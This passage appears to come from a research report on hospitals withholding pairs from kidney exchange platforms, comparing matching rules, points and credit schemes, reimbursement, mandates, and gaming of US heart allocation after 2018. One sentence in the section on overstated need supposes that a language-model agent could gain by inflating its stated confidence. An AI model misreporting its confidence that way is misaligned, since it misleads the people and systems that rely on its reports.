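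Suppose a hospital has an altruistic donor who could start a chain of about 20 transplants among the hospital's own patients. Another chain from the same donor would produce about 30 transplants, but only 10 of them at that hospital. If the allocator chooses the longer chain, the hospital has reason to keep the donor for itself, and if it chooses the shorter one, about 10 fewer patients receive transplants. Blum and Gölz prove that in the worst case every deterministic rule faces this choice, and that the number of transplants at stake grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

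Blum and Gölz use a semi-random model, because purely random pools usually contain either no long chains or one that reaches everybody, which would make the problem too easy. An adversary draws the compatibility graph, including every arrow inside each hospital, and the model then adds random arrows between hospitals, so few that only a vanishing share of pairs has one. These arrows reflect the assumption that a long chain in one hospital and a long chain in another probably have at least one link between them.

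The rule builds its chain in three stages.

1. For each hospital, the allocator finds a set of long, separate chains among that hospital's own pairs.
2. It searches outwards from the altruistic donor until it reaches one of these chains.
3. It joins the chains together, always moving from one hospital to another. To join two of them, it looks for an arrow from one of the last pairs in the first chain to one of the first pairs in the next, and drops the few pairs in between.

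An arrow between two given pairs is unlikely. But if the allocator can use any of the last 100 pairs in one chain and any of the first 100 in the next, any of 10,000 possible arrows could join them.

A hospital's share of the final chain therefore depends mostly on the length of its own chains, which it can extend by reporting more pairs. If the allocator chose chains based on their links to other hospitals, a hospital could hide some of those links to steer the choice towards its own patients.

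Blum and Gölz's benchmark for the rule is the longest chain whose visits to each hospital average at least s pairs in a row. The rule does not aim for the longest possible chain because they show that no rule can reach it without giving hospitals a reason to leave. A very long chain may visit a hospital many times, treating one patient each time, and break up chains that the hospital could have completed alone. With high probability, the rule produces a chain almost as long as the benchmark, and a hospital that hides pairs or diverts the chain can increase its number of transplants by only a vanishing fraction.

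In one example, the longest chain has about 6k transplants, where k is a large number, but only 2k are at the hospital with the altruistic donor. That hospital could do about 3k alone, so it would probably leave, and the other hospital would get none. The new rule produces about 5k transplants, 4k at the donor's hospital and k at the other. Both hospitals do better than they would if the platform chose the longest chain and the donor's hospital left.

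These results apply in the limit of very large pools. The theorem requires p·s² to grow faster than the fifth power of log n, where p is the probability of a random arrow, s is the number of pairs in a row at a single hospital, and n is the total number of pairs. This doesn't set a cut-off for a real pool, but it gives a sense of scale. With 1,000 pairs, the fifth power of the natural logarithm is almost 16,000, so even if p were one in ten, s would have to be about 400 for p·s² to reach that value.

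Blum and Gölz do not claim the rule is ready for use. It handles one altruistic donor at a time, although they believe it extends to several. Their model also assumes that no pairs arrive or leave while the chain is under way.

### Exchanges that no hospital would reject

A hospital can also turn down an exchange the allocator proposes. Ashlagi and colleagues cite reports from the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation that some hospitals did not commit to their assigned exchanges and carried out internal ones instead.

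Blom, Smeulders and Spieksma (2024), in *Rejection-proof mechanisms for multi-agent kidney exchange*, assume that the allocator already knows about every pair. The participants may be hospitals or whole countries, since several European countries now pool their pairs. The allocator proposes a set of exchanges. Each participant can then withdraw its pairs from some of them and use those pairs, along with any of its unmatched pairs, in internal exchanges. A proposal is rejection-proof if no participant can gain by doing this.

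In one example, a participant owns pairs a, b and c, and pairs 1 to 4 belong to someone else. The largest allocation has two three-way rings, one with a, 1 and 2 and the other with c, 3 and 4. It produces six transplants, two of them for the owner of a, b and c. That owner can instead accept the ring with a, reject the ring with c, and match b with c internally, which gives it three transplants but reduces the total to five. A rejection-proof rule would propose those five transplants from the start.

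Blom and colleagues give three rules that produce rejection-proof proposals.

- *Maximum Rejection-proof* finds the rejection-proof proposal with the most transplants. The computation is very hard, because the allocator has to check each proposal against every possible rejection, and working out a participant's best rejection can itself be an NP-hard problem.
- *Maximum Internal Transplants* gives priority to internal exchanges. It is quick to compute and resembles some current practice, but it can miss transplants.
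- *Reject-and-Rebuild* starts with a proposal, works out what each participant would reject, and revises the proposal until nobody would reject anything. It then adds any exchanges that are still possible among the unmatched pairs.

Blom and colleagues found that making proposals rejection-proof reduced the number of transplants only slightly on typical simulated pools. A follow-up, *An ETH-Tight FPT Algorithm for Rejection-Proof Set Packing* (2025), presents an algorithm intended to find such proposals faster. Its running time grows extremely fast only with one chosen feature of the problem instance, not with the size of the whole pool.

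For this report's problem, the weak point is the assumption that the allocator knows about every pair. Blom and colleagues give three reasons for it. Hospitals that work together often share information about their patients. A participant risks little by reporting its pairs, since it can still reject the proposal. Finding the best set of pairs to hide is computationally very hard, even for a participant that knows everyone else's pairs.

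The last argument is weaker than it seems, because a hospital can gain from withholding without finding the best strategy. It needs no computation to keep an A–O pair and an O–A pair and match them itself. However, Blom and colleagues tested a simple strategy in which a participant keeps the pairs it can match internally, and found that it typically didn't benefit the participant under their rules. They also found that participants generally gain more by rejecting exchanges than by withholding pairs.

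These results come from simulations, and the line of seven shows that they aren't guaranteed to hold in every case. Of the four largest allocations, only those that leave out pair 1 or pair 7 are rejection-proof, so the Maximum Rejection-proof rule must choose one of them. Whichever it chooses, one of the hospitals has a reason to hide two pairs. Once it does, no hospital would reject the allocation that rewards it, so the rule chooses that allocation.

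### The rules compared

| Rule | What hospitals may do | What the rule relies on | What it guarantees | Cost in transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix and Match | Hide any pairs and match them at home afterwards | Two-way exchanges only; no knowledge of typical pools | Hiding pairs never pays, whatever the others report | At most half on average over the coin flips; much less in simulations |
| Bonus mechanism | Hide any pairs and match them at home afterwards | Many hospitals, none too large; known blood-type frequencies; others report fully | Gain from hiding pairs shrinks to zero as hospitals are added | About 1% in large pools |
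| Semi-random chain rule | Hide pairs or divert the chain midway | Long chains inside hospitals; a few random links between them; others report fully | Gain is a vanishing fraction of the hospital's transplants | Almost none against a benchmark that can be well below the longest chain |
| Rejection-proof rules | Reject proposed exchanges and match at home | The allocator knows about every pair | Rejecting an exchange never pays; withholding sometimes does | Small in typical simulated pools |

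Mix and Match is the only one of these rules that fully protects against withholding, but it can also lose the most transplants in the worst case. The Bonus mechanism best fits the US evidence on withholding because it targets hospitals' practice of matching easy pairs with hard ones internally. However, its guarantee requires a pool with many easy pairs at once, which real pools may not have.

### Pools that change over time

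All of these rules, like the basic model of withholding, assume that the allocator runs once on a fixed set of pairs. Barkel and colleagues argue that analysing single runs does not show how programmes behave, because the exchanges chosen in one run change the pool for the next. They recommend simulating programmes over several years.

The incentive proofs count only the kidneys a hospital gets in the current run and the exchanges it arranges straight afterwards. In practice, an O–A pair that misses out in one lottery can enter the next, and a hospital can hold back an A–O pair for several runs while it watches which of its O–A pairs get a match. Mix and Match makes hiding pairs unprofitable within each run, but its proof does not cover holding a pair back for a later run.

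The Bonus mechanism's theorem applies to a large pool with many easy-to-match pairs. When Ashlagi and Roth wrote, however, the popular programmes received fewer than 50 pairs per period, and the first two runs of the UNOS pilot had 43 and 62 pairs. Easy pairs also leave quickly while hard ones stay, so the pool at any moment may contain few A–O pairs and many highly sensitised patients.

A platform that runs its allocator less often to build up a larger pool could lose the easy-to-match pairs that the Bonus mechanism is meant to attract. Barkel and colleagues describe simulations with data from two US programmes in which running the allocator often did not reduce the share of patients who got a kidney, while running it rarely could cause those pairs to leave.

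Ashlagi and Roth partly address the concern about pool size. Their simulations used at most 180 pairs and gave results close to those for very large pools, so the mechanism may not need a huge national programme. But they drew each simulated pool afresh at random, so it did not consist of the pairs left over from earlier runs. They list how a pool's composition changes over time as an open question. Researchers who do model several rounds mostly use running accounts, which credit a hospital for its past contributions.

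No platform appears to have adopted Mix and Match, the Bonus mechanism or the semi-random chain rule. Ashlagi and Roth present the Bonus mechanism as a proposal, and Barkel and colleagues' review of rules for programmes with several hospitals or countries names no platform that uses any of the three. The closest existing practice is the priority some programmes give to internal exchanges, which inspired one of Blom and colleagues' rules. Ashlagi and colleagues report that programmes gave this priority mainly to keep donors and patients close together, and that it was usually too weak to make full reporting worthwhile.

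## Points, reimbursement and mandates

Besides changing its matching rule, a platform can record what each hospital contributes and reward those contributions with later transplants. Insurers can cover the cost of taking part, and governments can require hospitals to report their pairs. All three depend on how much a submission is worth to the pool and how much of that value the hospital receives.

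### What a submission should earn

Agarwal and colleagues treat a platform like a firm that buys inputs and makes a product. Hospitals supply pairs, altruistic donors and patients without a donor. The platform uses them to produce transplants, which it allocates to hospitals in return for what they submit. By choosing which of the many O–A pairs to match, the platform can move a transplant from one hospital to another without changing the total.

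Let q be the yearly submissions of every type and f(q) the number of transplants the platform produces from them. Let p(i) be the reward, in expected transplants, that a hospital gets for one submission of type i. Submitting also has a cost, mainly the internal transplants the hospital gives up, and C(q) is that cost for all hospitals together, again counted in transplants. A hospital keeps submitting pairs of type i until the reward only just covers the cost of one more:

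p(i) = ∂C/∂q(i).

The hospitals as a group do best when f(q) − C(q) is as large as possible, which requires

∂f/∂q(i) = ∂C/∂q(i).

Both conditions hold if p(i) = ∂f/∂q(i), so the best reward for a submission is its marginal product. With a smaller reward, hospitals hold back pairs that would have increased the total number of transplants. With a larger one, they submit pairs that reduce it.

The platform can hand out only the transplants it produces. It can reward each submission with its marginal product and stay within this limit if returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling every kind of submission doubles the number of transplants. In the large pool with only types O and A, for instance, the marginal products given earlier add up to exactly the number of transplants.

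A small platform becomes more productive as it grows, so the marginal products of its submissions add up to more than its output. It therefore has to reward submissions with less than their marginal product, and the theorem includes an adjustment term for this. It should cut rewards most for submissions that hospitals would make almost regardless of the reward, because those cuts drive away the fewest pairs. The National Kidney Registry is large enough that the adjustment averages only about 0.0002 transplants per submission, so Agarwal and colleagues ignore it.

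Platforms instead use software that ignores which hospital a pair belongs to, so a hospital's reward for submitting a pair is that pair's own chance of a match. The registry simulation gives both numbers.

| Submission | Extra transplants it makes possible | Its chance of being matched |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic donor with type O blood | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| Over-demanded pair, few antibodies | 1.34 | 0.80 |
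| Self-demanded pair, PRA score below 50 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Under-demanded pair, few antibodies | about 0.05 | about 0.36 |

An over-demanded pair adds 1.34 transplants, well below the 2 that the simple formula gives, partly because one in five such pairs never gets a match. An altruistic donor adds fewer transplants than the four or five in a typical chain, because many of the chain's patients could have received a kidney through a cycle. Even so, platforms reward the most helpful submissions too little and the least helpful too much.

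In the earlier example, a hospital with two over-demanded pairs gets 2 transplants by matching them internally and can expect only 1.6 from the platform. If the platform credited the hospital with each pair's marginal product of 1.34 transplants, the hospital would get 2 × 1.34 = 2.68 and would do better to submit both.

At the same prices, a hospital with one A–O pair and one O–A pair would earn 1.34 + 0.05 = 1.39 for submitting both, so it would still match them internally and get two transplants. On these estimates it should, because the platform would produce only 1.39 extra transplants from the two pairs. Submitting both would be better only if the internal exchange would fail more than about 30% of the time. Marginal-product rewards therefore remove the incentive to withhold pairs when withholding reduces the total number of transplants, but they don't lead to full reporting.

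### Running a points account

Agarwal and colleagues propose a points mechanism to put these rewards into practice. The platform keeps a balance for each hospital, credits it for what it submits and deducts one point for each of its patients who gets a kidney. The optimiser then maximises the number of transplants without letting any hospital's balance fall below a minimum.

The platform awards the credit only when a transplant goes ahead. If it paid on submission, hospitals could earn points by registering pairs that had no real intention of taking part. Since some submissions never lead to a transplant, the credit for those that do has to be larger, so the platform divides the marginal product by the chance of a match:

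| Pair transplanted | Credit | Charge | Change in balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-demanded, few antibodies | 1.34 / 0.80 = 1.68 | 1 | +0.68 |
| Under-demanded, few antibodies | 0.05 / 0.36 = 0.14 | 1 | −0.86 |

On average, the hospital with two over-demanded pairs earns 2.68 points and uses 1.6 on those two patients. The remaining 1.08 would be enough for about one more transplant, perhaps for an O–A patient who would otherwise have waited.

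Points are useful only to a hospital that has other patients to spend them on and expects to stay on the platform. A small hospital that sees one easy-to-match pair every few years might reasonably prefer to match it internally, if it can.

The platform could explain the rates to hospitals in a single table. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the registry's submissions by blood type, antibody score and whether a donor came with a patient, and found that nine categories predicted marginal products well. The platform must still decide how strict to make the minimum balance. A strict minimum gives hospitals more reason to contribute. It may rule out some of the best allocations, but a pool with many interchangeable O–A pairs usually has others of the same size. The platform must also decide how often to update the rates, since frequent changes would confuse hospitals and old rates could become wrong.

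Economists have studied similar systems in other settings where people trade favours without money, and food banks use one to share out donated food. These systems usually do better than members acting alone, and they come close to the best possible result when members are patient and trade many times. That is encouraging for large hospitals, but the kidney proposal is based on a model of steady yearly flows and does not cover how a hospital would use its account strategically from one run to the next.

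Patients may also see the system as unfair. Suppose two O–A patients have the same antibodies and have waited equally long, but one is at a hospital that has submitted many A–O pairs. That patient goes first because of who else attends the hospital. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the account only keeps each hospital's transplants in line with its contributions over time. They also think the platform might need legal clarification under the US ban on buying organs, even though no donor receives money.

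### Keeping balances within bounds

A points system works badly if some balances grow without limit. A hospital with a huge surplus has little reason to earn more, and one with a huge debt has a reason to leave. *The Power of Two in Token Systems* (Ashlagi, Kerimov and Tamuz, 2024) studies when balances stay under control, and gives the example of a babysitting cooperative in Washington that collapsed when its tokens lost their value.

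In their model, one random hospital contributes an easy pair each period, and a few other hospitals, drawn at random, have a hard pair that could trade with it. The platform picks the hospital that has given most relative to what it has received. If only one hospital has a suitable pair, the platform has no choice, and balances keep drifting apart. If two do, choosing between them is enough to keep balances near their starting point, provided the hospitals are alike. The chance that a hospital is more than M points from its starting balance then falls at least as fast as 1/M.

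The result weakens when hospitals differ. Suppose hospital 1, one of two hospitals, supplies 30% of the easy pairs but has a 60% chance of filling each of the two places on the candidate list. In 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of periods, both candidates come from hospital 1, so the platform must choose it. Hospital 1 then receives at least 36% of the matches while supplying 30% of the easy pairs, so its debt keeps growing. If it supplied 40% of the easy pairs, the balances would stay bounded.

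Ashlagi, Kerimov and Tamuz also ran the rule on National Kidney Registry data, which include hospitals of very different sizes and mixes of patients. Each easy pair was compatible with very few hard pairs, though on average more than one, and the balances still stayed close to zero. The hospitals in the model make no decisions, so the result shows that the accounts could work but not that hospitals would report more pairs.

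### Crediting every pair equally

Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism*, designed a credit system under which reporting all its pairs is a best choice for a hospital, whatever the other hospitals do. The system credits each hospital for the number of pairs it reports, regardless of their type. The platform needs to know how many pairs each hospital receives on average per period.

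1. The platform adds 4k × (pairs reported − k) to the hospital's balance. If k is 3, a hospital that reports four pairs gains 12 credits, and one that reports two loses 12.
2. The optimiser finds the largest possible number of transplants and considers only allocations that reach it.
3. The platform goes through the hospitals in random order. If a hospital's balance is zero or more, the platform narrows the choice to the allocations that match the most of its pairs. If the balance is negative, it narrows the choice to those that match the fewest.
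4. A favoured hospital pays one credit for each transplant that this choice was worth, and a hospital that lost out receives the same number.

Hiding one pair lowers a hospital's balance by 4k credits. The proof compares the hospital that hid the pair with the same hospital had it reported the pair. When the honest version has a positive balance and the other a negative one, each transplant that the honest version gains uses one of its credits, while the other version earns one for missing out. Each such transplant closes the gap by two credits, so the honest version has gained 2k transplants by the time the gap closes. In the model, a hospital has at most 2k pairs per period, so hiding a pair can have gained it at most 2k − 1 transplants. With k = 3, the hospital gives up six later transplants to gain at most five now.

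This avoids the impossibility result from the line of seven pairs, which concerns a single run. A hospital may do badly in one run and recover in later ones. A second version also guarantees each hospital, in every run, at least as many transplants as it could do alone, which reduces the total by a few transplants. Both versions allow longer cycles and chains.

The mechanism relies on strong assumptions. Every pair must be matched in the period when it arrives or not at all, whereas real pairs can wait for months. Hajaj and colleagues say that extending the mechanism to pairs that stay longer "does not seem straightforward". Hospitals must also value a transplant years from now as much as one today. And the platform must get k from an outside source. If it estimated k from past reports, a hospital that had always withheld half its pairs would have a low k and lose nothing by continuing to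 withhold them.

Agarwal and colleagues object that the credits don't depend on a pair's type. An O–A pair, which adds about 0.05 transplants, earns as much credit as an A–O pair, which adds 1.34. This doesn't matter in the Hajaj model, where a hospital's only choice is whether to hide the pairs it receives. In practice a hospital also decides how hard to look for donors and whether to join. Equal credits give it no more reason to recruit an O donor than an A donor, and they reward it for registering large numbers of pairs that the allocator will probably never match.

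In simulations with data from the UNOS programme, the credit mechanism with full reporting produced noticeably more transplants than an ordinary allocator with hospitals that withheld every pair they could match themselves. The gain grew with the number of pairs per hospital. The simulations fixed each hospital's strategy, so they measure the benefit of full reporting without testing whether credits would lead hospitals to report fully.

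### What platforms have tried

Before points systems, most platforms rewarded a hospital for submitting an altruistic donor by matching one of its patients who had no donor. The National Kidney Registry ranked hospitals for these matches by how many altruistic donors each had given, minus how many such patients it had already matched. Even with this running balance, a hospital gets about one transplant for a blood type O donor who makes 1.74 possible.

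The UNOS pilot programme used the weights in its optimiser, which it also called points, though they are not a running balance. According to OPTN's *KPD Priority Points*, a conference of transplant professionals noted in March 2012 that centres might be keeping their easy pairs for internal exchanges. The programme gave 75 points to a match between a donor and patient at the same hospital, compared with 125 for a highly sensitised patient. Sandholm, Gentry and colleagues (2013) reran 15 past match runs with 0, 75, 200 and 9,999,999 points for same-hospital matches, the last being enough to force the software to choose them. A larger bonus makes it safer for a hospital to report its easy pairs, but it does so by having the platform carry out the exchange the hospital would have done anyway.

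The National Kidney Registry went further with its Center Liquidity Contribution scheme, which began after the period covered by Agarwal and colleagues' data. The registry gives positive credits for easy-to-match pairs and negative credits for hard-to-match ones, as Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2023) describe in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes When Cycle Length Is Unbounded*. Ashlagi, Kerimov and Tamuz trace the scheme to Ashlagi and Roth's suggestion of a "frequent flyer" programme for hospitals.

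Accounts differ on how the registry sets the credits. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, as far as they knew, it did not use marginal products. Ashlagi, who was also an author of that paper, later wrote with others that it rewards hospitals for their marginal contribution. The registry may have changed the formula in between, or the later paper may use "marginal contribution" loosely.

The National Kidney Registry's *Quarterly Report* (2021) lists the ten hospitals with the most transplants from match offers "driven" by the scheme during 2020.

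| Hospital | Match offers | Transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | 100 | 38 |
| Madison (University of Wisconsin) | 56 | 20 |
| Cornell | 62 | 17 |
| Colorado | 65 | 15 |
| UC San Diego | 28 | 13 |
| Brigham | 29 | 10 |
| Minnesota | 41 | 9 |
| NYU | 12 | 7 |
| Cincinnati | 12 | 6 |
| Rush | 17 | 6 |

These add up to 141 transplants, about a fifth of the roughly 700 that the registry arranged that year. Some would probably have happened without the scheme, and the table doesn't show whether hospitals had started submitting pairs they used to withhold.

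The same report lists the balances of 29 member hospitals in January 2021. Thirteen were positive, fifteen negative and one zero, and they ranged from −14,830 at Mount Sinai to +15,880 at Minnesota. Four of the five hospitals with the most registry transplants in 2020 had negative balances: Madison, Mayo Clinic Arizona, UC San Francisco and UCLA. Three of those four appeared in Agarwal and colleagues' data as heavy or moderate users of the registry. A hospital can therefore send much of its work through a platform and still use more credit than it earns. A strict minimum balance would affect some of the registry's most active members.

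The scheme was running by mid-2018, when the period covered by the National Kidney Registry's *Paired Exchange Results Quarterly Report* (2019) begins, and was still running in September 2021, when the National Kidney Registry (2021) listed its top contributors. Nobody appears to have compared submissions before and after it began. The registry grew rapidly over these years, but it also made many other changes. In 2024, the registry attributed its growth to web pages that help patients find donors, donors it had referred to member hospitals, and compatible pairs looking for a better match, but did not mention the credits.

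Compatible pairs also contribute in return for a reward, but it goes to the patient, as a better match, instead of to the hospital. Agarwal and colleagues had no compatible pairs in their data. The most similar pairs they had were the over-demanded and self-demanded pairs whose patients have few antibodies, and the over-demanded ones add more transplants than any other kind of pair.

### Paying the cost of taking part

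Hospitals also stay away because participating brings costs they would not have if they arranged exchanges themselves, and points cannot fix this. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the size of these costs with round numbers. Suppose each submission costs a hospital $10,000 in fees, tests and staff time, and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000. Each submission then costs the hospital the equivalent of 10,000/50,000 = 0.20 of a transplant. Society values a transplant at about $1.1 million, so for society the same cost is equivalent to less than 0.01 of a transplant.

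The hospital with two over-demanded pairs can expect to lose a total of 0.40 of a transplant by submitting both, compared with doing 2 transplants at home. The table shows how many transplants it can expect if it submits them.

| | Hospital pays the costs | Insurers reimburse the costs |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward (chance of a match) | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Points at marginal product | 2.28 | 2.68 |

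Points change the hospital's decision here when reimbursement alone doesn't, but only by a thin margin. The $50,000 estimate of a transplant's value to a hospital is generous because it includes a 50% markup on costs. If the true value were $25,000, the cost per submission would double to 0.40, and the hospital would get only 1.88 from submitting both pairs, so it would keep them even with points. With both points and reimbursement, it would submit them at either value.

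The result is different for a hospital with only an O–A pair. Today it can expect 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16 of a transplant from submitting the pair. Under points it would expect 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so it would do better to leave the pair out unless somebody covered the cost. Leaving it out would barely affect the pool, but the patient would lose a chance of a kidney, and the hospital would have less reason to join at all.

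The platform could not solve this by raising its rewards, because marginal-product rewards already use up all the transplants it produces. The money has to come from outside the platform. The registry receives about 720 submissions a year, so adding 0.20 transplants to each reward would commit it to about 140 more transplants than the 270 or so it produces.

Insurers are the obvious source of funding because they gain most of the financial benefit. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, covers almost all Americans with kidney failure, and each transplant saves it about $270,000 compared with dialysis. When the hospital submits its two over-demanded pairs instead of trading them internally, the country gains 0.68 of a transplant on average. That saves insurers about $180,000, and reimbursing the hospital would cost $20,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the policy's net savings,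 because an insurer would also have to reimburse hospitals for pairs they would have submitted anyway.

In 2012, Michael Rees and co-authors called for a standard charge for exchange kidneys, arguing that costs kept hospitals out. The National Kidney Registry has introduced a standard financial model for hospitals to pay each other, according to *The NKR 175 Transplants in One Year* (Veale and Hil, 2021). This saves hospitals from negotiating a price for each kidney, but the receiving hospital still has to recover the money from an insurer. By 2019, some private insurers had begun to cover the costs of using a platform.

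Agarwal and colleagues recommend points and reimbursement together, because each deals with a separate cause of the lost transplants.

### Requiring hospitals to take part

A government could instead make hospitals use a national platform. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada each require participation in a single national programme. If every hospital complied fully and platforms were at least as productive as hospitals working alone, a mandate would recover all the transplants lost to fragmentation, without points.

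A mandate does not have to create a monopoly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that about 1,840 donors a year enter kidney exchange in the United States, three to four times the registry's share. A single platform four times the registry's size would produce 0.555 transplants per donor, compared with 0.547 for two platforms each twice its size. Over 1,840 donors, the difference is about 15 transplants a year.

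Competition may be worth more than that. While competing for hospitals, US platforms improved their software and introduced chains spread over months and vouchers that let a person donate now and give a relative priority later. They also run their allocators often. Hajaj and colleagues report that the National Kidney Registry ran its allocator several times a day, while the Canadian and UK programmes ran theirs four times a year. An easy-to-match pair in a quarterly programme may wait up to three months for the next run, which gives the hospital another reason to match it internally.

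Enforcing a ban on internal exchanges is harder, because a regulator can count the exchanges that hospitals carry out but not the pairs they never report. A hospital could disguise an internal exchange as two direct donations. More seriously, it could obey the ban and do nothing for its pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the platform matches half of the pairs it receives, the hospital can match 30% internally, and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000. Without a mandate, the hospital submits its pairs if submitting each one costs less than (0.5 − 0.3) × $50,000 = $10,000. If the law forbids internal exchanges, the hospital's only alternative to the platform is no exchange, so it submits if the cost is below 0.5 × $50,000 = $25,000. The table gives the transplants per 100 pairs.

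| Hospital's cost per submission | No mandate | Internal exchanges banned |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | 50, all through the platform | 50, all through the platform |
| $10,000 to $25,000 | 30, all internal | 50, all through the platform |
| Above $25,000 | 30, all internal | 0 |

Whether the mandate helps therefore depends on how many hospitals have high costs. Reimbursement makes the mandate safer because it moves hospitals out of the bottom row.

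A regulator that could see every pair in a clinic still could not make staff look for more. Many donors come forward only because a coordinator explains exchange to a patient's family. Suppose the hospital above would rather not submit its pairs, and a share r of its 100 possible pairs depends on this effort. Without a mandate, the hospital recruits all 100 pairs and matches 30 of them. With a mandate, it stops recruiting, and the platform matches half of the remaining 100 × (1 − r) pairs. If r is more than 40%, the mandate reduces the number of transplants.

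In the United States, a mandate would probably also need an act of Congress, and a regulator would have to choose which private platforms qualify. This is why Agarwal and colleagues present points and reimbursement as more practical, although they accept that a mandate would be simpler.

### Credits between countries

National programmes face the same problem as hospitals when they cooperate. Austria and the Czech Republic began exchanging kidneys in 2016, and Portugal, Spain and Italy in 2018, according to *IP Solutions for International Kidney Exchange Programmes* (2019). Sweden, Norway and Denmark also run a joint programme, and *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* mentions one that Australia and New Zealand announced in 2019. Portugal, Spain and Italy each matched their own pairs before seeking matches abroad, much as US hospitals do. No authority can force a country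 to stay in a joint programme, so researchers have focused on credits.

Benedek and colleagues use a system proposed by Klimentova and co-authors. In each round, the programme calculates a fair number of transplants for each country, then adds any credit or subtracts any debt from the last round to set the country's target. Among the allocations with the most transplants, it picks the one closest to the targets. A country that receives fewer transplants than its target carries the difference forward as credit, or as debt if it receives more.

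In one of their examples, two countries can produce five transplants together, while alone country 1 could do none and country 2 could do two. The only allocation with five transplants gives three to country 1 and two to country 2, so country 2 gains nothing from joining. The Shapley value, a common measure of a fair share, is the average number of transplants a country adds over every order in which the countries could join. With two countries, it splits the gain from cooperation equally. Cooperation adds three transplants here, so country 1 should get 1.5 and country 2 should get 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Country 2 therefore starts the next round with a credit of 1.5 transplants, and country 1 with a debt of 1.5.

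The credit also gives country 2 a reason to report its pairs. If it had kept them at home, it would still have had its two transplants but no credit. This incentive weakens if further rounds are unlikely, since country 1 could leave while still in debt.

In simulations with up to ten countries, allocations based on the best measure of a fair share kept countries within 0.9% of that share on average, without reducing the number of transplants. The simulations allowed cycles of any length, which no real programme could carry out. With only short cycles, the allocator has fewer allocations with the same number of transplants to choose from, so real programmes might find it harder to keep countries close to their fair shares.

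Credits also leave room for misreporting. Countries can set their own limits on international cycles, such as how many of their pairs may take part in a row. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (2025) gives an example in which a country declares a limit of zero, which keeps it out of international cycles. If the programme simply picks the largest total, this country gets two transplants instead of the one it would have had by stating its true limit. Other countries can check a donor's blood type, but only the country itself knows its true limit.

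## Overstated need and allocators that learn from reports

A hospital can withhold an A–O pair from a kidney platform without lying, and a lab test would soon expose a false blood type. Many allocators depend on claims that are harder to check, such as how urgent a case is or how much of a resource a participant needs. A hospital describing a patient, or a language-model agent stating its confidence in an answer, can gain by inflating such a claim. In the US system for allocating donor hearts, a well-documented example, a patient's priority depends partly on treatments that the hospital chooses.

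### Treatments that set a patient's priority

The national system offers each donor heart to waiting patients in order of priority. Until October 2018 it had three priority tiers, and most patients were in the highest. It now has six, called statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. A patient's status depends mainly on treatment, on the assumption that patients who need stronger support are sicker.

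The 2018 change moved some treatments up and others down, as *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains. The balloon pump, which doctors place in the body's main artery to inflate and deflate in time with the heartbeat, moved up and now qualifies a patient for status 2. Stable patients with a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a pump that surgeons implant for long-term use and that patients can go home with, moved down to status 4.

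A hospital that chooses between the two devices is therefore also choosing the patient's place in the queue. If it picks the balloon pump for that reason, its report is still accurate, because the patient does have the pump. But the effect on the allocation is the same as that of a false report, because the patient looks more urgent than they are. The choice can also harm the patient, since a balloon pump can cause bleeding and reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs.

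Liver allocation leaves hospitals much less room to overstate patients' need. It ranks patients by the MELD score, which is calculated from laboratory tests, according to UChicago Medicine's *Hospitals given latitude to select heart transplant candidates*.

### What hospitals did after the rules changed

*Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival* uses national records from 2015 to 2021 to compare the support patients had before a heart transplant under the old and new rules. Its table covers patients who received only a heart.

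| Support before the transplant | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 33% |
| Balloon pump | 7% | 28% |
| Impella (a small pump threaded into the heart) | 1% | 5% |
| ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) | 1% | 5% |
| Long-term LVAD | 49% | 30% |

These figures overstate how much doctors changed their practice. The new rules send hearts to patients with balloon pumps first, so those patients would make up a larger share of recipients even if hospitals had not changed their treatments. Data on patients when they join the waiting list avoid this problem.

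Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared 1,567 adults who joined the list between December 2018 and April 2019 with 1,606 who joined in the same months a year earlier. To estimate the distribution of patients if hospitals had carried on as before, they assigned the earlier patients to the new statuses by treatment, diagnosis and blood-flow measurements. The share of patients in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected, while the shares in statuses 3, 4 and 6 were all lower.

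The share of new patients with a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points, and the share on ECMO rose by 1.2. The share listed through exceptions rose by 12 points. In an exception, a hospital argues that a patient who doesn't meet the standard criteria for a status is as urgent as the patients in it. The share listed with low doses of inotropes, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, fell by 18 points.

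Anubodh Varshney and co-authors tested whether medical practice might have moved towards temporary pumps anyway. They looked at patients admitted with cardiogenic shock, when a failing heart can't supply the organs with enough blood. Only hospitals that perform heart transplants had a reason to respond to the new rules. The share of these patients on temporary mechanical support rose from 25% to 43% at transplant hospitals but barely changed at other hospitals, going from 24.5% to 24.1%, according to CTSNet's *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock*.

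The comparison is small. At the other hospitals, only 13 of 53 patients were on support before the change and 20 of 83 after it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of receiving support at a transplant hospital roughly doubled, but Physician's Weekly gives a range of 1.13 to 4.24 for the odds ratio. The study is strong evidence that the rules changed practice, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

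Patients with restrictive, hypertrophic, or congenital heart disease also moved up the queue. Most joined the list at status 4 but had status 2 by the time of their transplant. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that this seemed to happen through balloon pumps and not through the exceptions that the rules provide for these diseases. The comparison does not rule out that some of these patients became sicker while they waited.

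The 2018 reform aimed to reduce the need for exceptions, but they now account for about 30–40% of listings. Regional boards of clinicians approve more than 95% of requests, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*. The boards review a request only after the patient has the higher status, so the patient may already have a new heart by then, as the study's title indicates.

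### One patient on several lists

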